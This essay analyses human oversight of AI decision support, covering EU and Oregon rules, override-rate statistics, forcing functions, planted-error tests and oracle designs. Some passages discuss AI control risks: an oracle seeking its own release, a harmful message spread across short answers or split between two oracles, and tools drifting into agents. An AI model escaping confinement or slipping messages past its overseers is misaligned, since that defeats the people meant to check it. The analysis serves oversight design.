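The stop button matters least for a confined model, because it has no ongoing actions to interrupt. The provision on automation bias matters much more. It refers in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so EU legislators evidently did not assume that a system is harmless if it only gives advice.

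The EU AI Act only requires suppliers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and awareness may not change what people do. In the Bayreuth experiment, telling investors about the bank's interest had no detectable effect on how far they followed its chatbot. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier could include a clear warning, and its customer could still give each reviewer only three minutes per file. Article 26 requires the customer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no limit on their workload.

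The strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as their faces. Users may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Separate verification prevents one person from copying the other's answer, though both can still make the same mistake on a blurred image.

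None of these duties applies yet. They were due to cover most high-risk uses from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing technical standards among other reasons. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

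Article 14 already has some influence on how regulators read the GDPR. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, cites the article to help clarify the purpose of human intervention. The GDPR itself may change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on July 1 that proposed amendments were still before EU legislators.

### Oregon's promise to stand behind the output

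Oregon's state government took a simpler approach in a June 2026 policy on its own use of AI. Under *Human in the loop documentation* (State of Oregon, 2026), review is complete when a responsible person has checked that the facts are right and the output suits its purpose, and is "willing to stand behind" it. The reviewer should be able to say honestly that if the output is wrong, "it's on me".

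For low-risk internal work, the reviewer skims the output and checks any facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. Checking a sample may be enough for repetitive tasks such as converting scanned pages into text. Higher-risk uses need more detailed review requirements and specific safeguards.

The EU rules mostly concern what a reviewer is able to do, while Oregon's rule concerns what the reviewer is accountable for. Accountability gives the reviewer a personal reason to read the draft, which a right to override does not. But Oregon's rule produces weaker evidence that the reviewer read it. For many uses, Oregon accepts an ordinary approval, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, which doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on it. Logs and audits are required only where an agency thinks they are needed.

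Holding reviewers personally responsible also works poorly for judgment calls. A reviewer who approves a wrong date may have to answer for it later. But if five students deserve a scholarship equally and the model picks one, nobody can show that the choice was wrong, so the reviewer risks nothing by approving it.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

All these rules assume that people can oversee software if the law gives them the job. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that, on the available evidence, people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He also thought the policies did harm by making flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt an unreliable risk score, reassure the public that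 an official has the last word, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The proposal would then need democratic review and approval. Manheim and Homewood also think human involvement can provide effective control, but only if someone designs the system for it and can make a substantive argument that the control works.

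One argument for the existing rules is that a duty to review gives people something to enforce. Uber's drivers could challenge the review done in Kraków because the law distinguishes a real review from a symbolic one. Uber had to describe its process, and judges could check that description against the evidence. Without the duty, Uber could have said that its software decided, and the drivers would have had fewer grounds for demanding an explanation.

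This defence is convincing where courts examine the review, as they did in Amsterdam, and much less convincing where a signature is enough. Even in Amsterdam, enforcement was slow and limited. The 2023 ruling gave three drivers a right to information, and the 2026 fine came more than three years after the last of the deactivations it punished. In both cases, organisations that campaign for workers or civil rights supported the drivers. A student who receives a signed rejection letter from the foundation has no such support and may never suspect that the review was nominal, so Green's concern about false reassurance remains.

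### Five tests for a real review

These cases and rules suggest that if a student challenged the foundation, a court would ask whether its scholarship reviewer had the authority to depart from the model's recommendation and whether she used it in time. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises British employers that a human must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect. A right of appeal afterwards is useful, but it does not make the original rejection a human decision.

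She would also need information beyond the recommendation, such as the student's full file, and the competence to use it to recognise a bad recommendation. A bank employee who sees only a SCHUFA score can accept or ignore it but has nothing to check it against.

None of these texts sets a minimum time per case, but the requirements mean little if the reviewer doesn't have enough time. If a file takes twenty minutes to read and the reviewer approves forty recommendations an hour, she can't have considered all the relevant data, whatever her qualifications.

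These tests concern what a reviewer could have done. Records of her departing from the system's output are evidence of what she did, so Uber's lack of examples of this counted against it.

### What an override rate can prove

Suppose a reviewer saw 1,000 recommendations from a model and overrode 20, or 2%, and that all 20 recommendations were wrong. If the model made 22 mistakes in total, she caught about 90% of them. If it made 200, she caught 10%. The override rate is the same in both cases, so a low rate cannot by itself show that a review is nominal. An organisation with an accurate model should not lose a case merely because its reviewers usually agree with the model.

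The rate becomes more informative if someone estimates the model's error rate independently, for example by having other experts decide a sample of files without seeing the recommendations. If reviewers override a share *o* of all recommendations, and a share *f* of all recommendations is wrong, then

share of mistakes caught ≤ *o* / *f*

This is an upper limit because some overrides may have reversed recommendations that were right. If *o* is 2% and *f* is 20%, the reviewers caught at most a tenth of the mistakes, which would be strong evidence against them. The calculation works for errors about eligibility or exam results, but not for a choice among equally deserving students, because there is no error rate to estimate. For those choices, the foundation would have to vary the recommendation and see whether the reviewer's decision changed.

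The longer a record with no overrides is, the more strongly it suggests that the reviewer almost never departs from the model. A reviewer who overrides 1% of recommendations would have no overrides in a run of 20 about 82% of the time, but in a run of 300 only about 5% of the time. Even a long record doesn't show whether she should have overridden any of the recommendations.

A high override rate can mislead too, especially if reviewers know that a court may count overrides. Suppose the foundation sets a quota, and a reviewer who used to approve everything now reverses a random 10% of yes-or-no recommendations. The model's D falls only from 1 to 0.8. If the model is right 95% of the time, the final decisions are now right only 86% of the time.

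The Amsterdam court wanted to see cases in which the Kraków team had talked to a driver before deciding, not only a count of reversals. By that standard, a note showing that the foundation's reviewer phoned a student's school and then agreed with the model would be better evidence of a human decision than an unexplained override.

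## Ways to keep decisions with people, and pressures against them

### Deciding before reading the draft

The foundation's reviewer could more easily show that she had made a decision herself if she had written down her answer before opening the model's draft. The foundation could also require board members to read the application and record a vote and a reason before seeing the model's recommendation. They could still change their votes if the recommendation persuaded them, but they would have formed their first impressions without it.

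In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this as one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that interrupt a quick judgment so that people think a problem through. Doctors already used such steps, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, clicking a button or waiting 30 seconds.

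When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion right away picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, while people with a forcing step did so 48% of the time. The right ingredient was found 8% of the time by people who saw the suggestion right away, 27% by people with a forcing step, and 49% by people with no AI, so the forcing steps recovered just under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second pause.

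The steps also had drawbacks. Across all questions, the two groups with AI did about equally well, which suggests that people with a forcing step rejected some good advice too. Participants tended to dislike and distrust the designs that protected them best. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient and the best substitute, only people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted bad advice significantly better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

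*Judge first, then ask*, an online training module, summarises some newer tests, including one in which Agudo and colleagues varied whether 150 people judged before or after seeing a simulated AI's advice. Those who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but those who saw the advice first did better when it was right. Judging first therefore improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong often enough. For example, if it raises accuracy by 20 percentage points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the model is right, it helps only if the model is wrong more than 5/(20 + 5), or 20%, of the time. With a very accurate model, the foundation would give up some accuracy by judging first to keep its independence.

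In a stricter version, the person and the model answer separately, and a tie-breaker settles any disagreement. The module describes a March 2026 reanalysis of ten datasets, covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, in which this procedure scored 4.45 points higher than showing people the model's advice first. The weakest performers gained about 8 points and the strongest under 2. The tie-breaker settled between a fifth and nearly half of the cases, depending on the subject. For the foundation's 300 applications, that would mean between 60 and 150 extra decisions.

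The model's decision power (D) under this procedure has a simple form. If neither the board nor the tie-breaker sees the model's answer, the model settles only the cases on which those two differ, so

D = P(board and tie-breaker disagree)

D, the rate at which the board and tie-breaker disagree, is small for questions with clear answers. But the researchers who compared safety proposals for *TASTE* agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion or filtering. If the board and tie-breaker agreed that rarely on hard judgment calls, D would be 0.47, and a model with one of the three votes could decide nearly half of those calls.

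Recording a view first also makes influence easier to measure. If the model's favoured option is picked at random from two, D equals the share of people who switch when that option differs from their recorded view, minus the share who switch when it matches. Among analysts in Anthropic's trial who had already taken a side, D was 0.53, compared with 0.72 for all the analytical decisions. This difference does not clearly show that judging first reduces influence, because analysts who took a side early may have been harder to sway anyway. The foundation's estimate would be rougher, because its model's choices would differ from the board's more often on difficult files.

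The module advises against arguing with the model after a disagreement. It cites a study of 72 consultants using GPT-4, in which challenging and fact-checking the model led it to produce more persuasive arguments for the same conclusion. Checking a census table or asking a colleague would be a better next step.

### Hearing the case for each option

According to KIberblick, the researchers who ran Anthropic's trial suggest that an agent could make the best case for every option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. The trial tested neither approach, because every agent favoured one side.

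In a 2024 test of a related method called debate, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. This is encouraging, but the questions had right answers. If the board has to decide which valley should get flood warnings first, a debate may only show that there are good arguments for each.

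A two-sided draft makes no recommendation, so the model can influence the decision only through which options it includes and how well it argues for each. If it writes three vivid paragraphs for the dam and one dull one for the warning system, the board may still favour the dam. The foundation could check for this by giving comparable readers drafts written by different models, or by having someone who supports the warning system rewrite the weaker case. It could also let the board name one of the options, since a model that chooses both still decides what the board compares. These measures give reviewers more to read, and they may already have only a few minutes per draft.

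An AI system could also hold back its answer and prompt people to think. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the behavioural research organisation BIT, reports a test of this with 3,793 British and American adults. In one scenario, participants imagined being a taxi driver choosing between two routes to the airport, where one route made drivers late 15% of the time and the other 11%. Half learned that they had taken the better route but been unlucky, and the rest that the trip had gone well. Without AI, the bad luck raised the share who would choose the worse route next time by 32 percentage points, compared with only 10 points when participants had to consult a chatbot that gave direct advice. A chatbot that encouraged reflection without giving answers helped significantly less than the one that gave advice.

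The reflective chatbot did better on a moral question. It made people more consistent across two versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. This fits the idea that prompting is more useful where there is no correct answer to withhold, although more consistent answers do not necessarily show better judgment.

Only 65% of participants using the reflective chatbot finished the experiment, compared with 94% of those without AI. Almost as many people dropped out when the chatbot gave direct answers, so most probably left because they had to use a chatbot at all. The dropouts also make the comparisons less reliable, since the people who stayed may have been more patient than those who left.

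### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Airport security staff spend hours looking at X-rays of harmless bags, which makes it easy to miss a weapon. Some machines therefore insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag and afterwards display a notice that it was a test. The foundation could do something similar by changing a figure in a few drafts before they reach the reviewer. A second person would keep a list of the changes and make sure none reached the board.

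Planting errors gives an estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches, which an override rate doesn't measure. Suppose she finds 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, and also finds 35 real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 35/0.7 = 50 real errors, and she missed about 15. The estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted errors her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. It will also be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

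*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial of how doctors respond to errors in AI suggestions. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and access to AI suggestions. For half the physicians, three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. One of these gave the wrong diagnosis for a patient with drooping eyelids and cited a muscle test that was not in her file.

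Physicians given the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It does show that completing such a course doesn't guarantee careful review. In an earlier American study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

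Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch factual mistakes. A reviewer might catch every wrong population figure and still accept whatever the model recommends on judgment calls. The foundation could test for this by measuring D on files it has already decided, varying the recommendations that reviewers see. This would not affect any real applicant, but it would take time from current files, and reviewers might behave differently if they recognised the exercise.

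### Restricting the answer

People can also restrict the model's output so tightly that it leaves no room for persuasion. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle* that can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. As a worst case, they assumed that the system is extremely intelligent and will give any answer that leads to its release. Safety then depends on leaving every such answer off the list. In the simplest case, the foundation asks whether a project will finish on time and accepts only yes or no.

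A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information. A string of *b* bits, each either 0 or 1, can distinguish 2ᵇ options, so sixteen options take four bits. The average is lower if the reader can partly predict the answer. If a model answers yes to 90% of yes-or-no questions, each answer carries about 0.47 bits on average.

However, a short answer can decide a large matter, as with the application number that could direct $40 million to a dam. The answer to "Should we evacuate the valley tonight?" is only one bit, but it could determine whether hundreds of people survive. If the mayor always does what the model recommends, D can be 1 even for a one-bit answer.

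A series of short answers can also carry a longer message. Twenty yes-or-no replies allow more than a million combinations, which might be enough for a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle maximize only its reward for the current answer. In their example, a question has 1,024 possible answers, so identifying one takes ten bits, but people trust only five-bit messages. Asking two oracles for five bits each is safe if someone can check the first half before requesting the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

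One of their examples is very close to the foundation's work. If people ask an oracle which research project to fund and then fund only that one, they have nothing to compare it with when they judge the advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. This makes the advice testable, but the foundation would have to spend money on a project nobody had chosen on its merits.

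Another drawback of a restricted answer is that it omits the reasons. A reviewer who receives only "project 17" can't look for a wrong population figure or a missing alternative. She must assess the project from scratch or accept the answer on trust, and in a busy office she seems more likely to accept it.

Companies now sell models with narrow outputs for a different purpose. *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026) tested 14 systems, most of them *decision models*, which return a choice and a probability instead of words. Some are reportedly dozens or hundreds of times cheaper and faster than a large language model. Such an output leaves little room for manipulation, but software can easily act on it automatically because no person has to interpret it.

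### Answers written as if nobody will read them

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, can give long answers. It addresses the problem that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Occasionally, at random, the system hides a forecast from everyone (an *erasure*). An automatic process later compares the hidden forecast with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If people see the forecast, the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore earns the most reward by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

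In the simulation, a company's profit depends partly on the published forecast. A company that would earn 6 without a published forecast earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*f* when forecast *f* is published. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts would settle on 10.5, because publishing that forecast makes it come true. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and the company then earns 7.8. The oracle is wrong about the profit after publication because it predicts what the company would earn if nothing were published, but it has no incentive to push the profit up or down.

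*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the incentive disappears because the oracle's reward does not depend on the actual state of the world, which a published answer can influence. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

In the original design, people can ask the oracle only questions whose outcomes an automatic process can score. If they ask whether a medical treatment works and an erasure hides the answer, they still have to test the treatment. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might take the second's published answer into account.

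Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs remove means or motives for manipulation, which would be valuable with a scheming oracle. Neither necessarily lowers D, since the board may still follow every answer, and they would do little about a well-meaning board that has stopped reading applications.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues made a broader proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, goals, and *affordances*, meaning ways to act on the world. Their proposed *Scientist AI* would have intelligence but no goals or affordances. It would build theories to explain the available data, use them to answer questions, and estimate its own uncertainty. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

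Such a system could estimate how many people each of the five sound applications would protect, and how uncertain each estimate is, without ranking the applications. The board would still have to choose between a cheap warning system for many people and a dam that protects a few people much better. This design separates facts from values more clearly than the others do. The separation is incomplete because someone has to define "protected", and if the model does so, it makes one of the board's choices.

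Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail around AI agents. Suppose an agent wants to pay an invoice, and the foundation blocks any payment with more than a 1% estimated chance of serious harm. People chose the 1% threshold, but the Scientist AI's estimate determines whether each payment goes through. If software applies that estimate automatically, the Scientist AI no longer only explains and predicts. It has an affordance, and high decision power within the limits that people set. This may well be sensible, since the alternative could be an agent with no guardrail.

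Some older arguments challenge the idea that a system like this would stay passive. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. A system that only predicts would be less exposed to this problem than one that plans, but many users will want plans. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that agentic behaviour could emerge unexpectedly, and they outline ways to guard against it.

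### Why tools lose to agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to advice will lose out to systems that act. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If people account for a share *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, if a model takes 30 minutes to write a draft and a reviewer takes 30 minutes to check it, writing the draft instantly would only double the pace. Any further speed-up would have to come from shortening or removing the review.

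Branwen notes that people can also become a source of errors. In *advanced chess*, where people and computers play as a team, humans at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. As the programs improved, the humans contributed less, and around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Chess games have a clear winner, but no final score can show that the foundation's board made things worse by overruling a model about which town to help first.

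His second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, run an experiment, or use more computing on a difficult question. The foundation's confined model can only read the application, while an agent could ask the applicant for a missing flood map. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose only to give advice, so with suitable training it should do at least as well as a tool. This seems right about capability, but it omits the harm an agent can do when it acts badly, which is the reason for confining a model. An organisation can also get part of the advantage from a confined model by having it list the information it needs and letting staff request it.

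Efficiency is another argument for partial automation. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier radiologist study, ran an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's predictions. That policy deliberately sets D to 1 for the automated cases. It makes sense for statements that someone can eventually verify, but there is no comparable record of accuracy for a model's confidence about which of five sound projects to fund.

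*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that companies make their AI systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It also argues that training a system to solve harder problems tends to make it more driven, so companies can't get a docile tool just by wanting one.

Many AI products did much more than give advice by late 2026. The coding agent in Anthropic's trial could run the analysis as well as advise on it. If Mowshowitz is right that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews, the company has automated much of the checking too. Decision models go further in one respect, because their output suits software that needs a choice but not an explanation. This doesn't mean that people have handed over the largest decisions, but an organisation that wants a confined model increasingly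 has to choose one deliberately and accept that it will do less of the work than an agent would.

### When delay is worth its cost

Speed matters much less for some decisions than for others. A high-frequency trading firm that waits for human approval loses the trade, but a foundation can usually take another month over a dam that will stand for 50 years. Extra review is worth its cost if

(reduction in the chance of a mistake) × (loss from a mistake) > cost of review + cost of delay

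Suppose a thorough review of the dam costs $10,000, a month's delay costs $50,000, and funding the wrong dam would waste $10 million. The review is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than 0.6 percentage points. For a $20,000 grant, the same review would have to lower the chance of wasting the whole grant by more than 50 percentage points, even if delay cost nothing. The foundation should therefore spend most of its reviewers' time on the few largest decisions, and might reasonably automate some small ones.

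This answers Branwen's economic argument when a decision is slow and high-stakes and no rival could act first. It is weaker in an emergency, when people may drown while the board deliberates, and in any competition where delay would let someone less careful decide first. Large decisions also contain many small ones. The board may spend a month discussing the dam but accept within minutes the model's choice of how to measure flood damage, and that choice could determine what the board decides.

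### Losing the ability to check

These designs assume that people remain able to judge the model's work. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that automation deprives people of practice, and concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs that doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres lost skill after the centres introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of it.

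By contrast, BIT found no significant lasting effect when participants who had used its chatbots answered new questions without them. They had used AI for only a few minutes, which is too little time to lose a skill and probably too little to learn one.

Judging before reading the draft gives reviewers some practice, but *Judge first, then ask* recommends it for improving a single decision and doesn't claim that it preserves skills. A more direct way to preserve them would be for the foundation's reviewers to handle some applications entirely without the model. Doing this for 30 of the 300 applications, at 30 minutes each, would take 15 hours per grant round. If those applications were chosen at random, the foundation would also learn how its reviewers decide without a draft.
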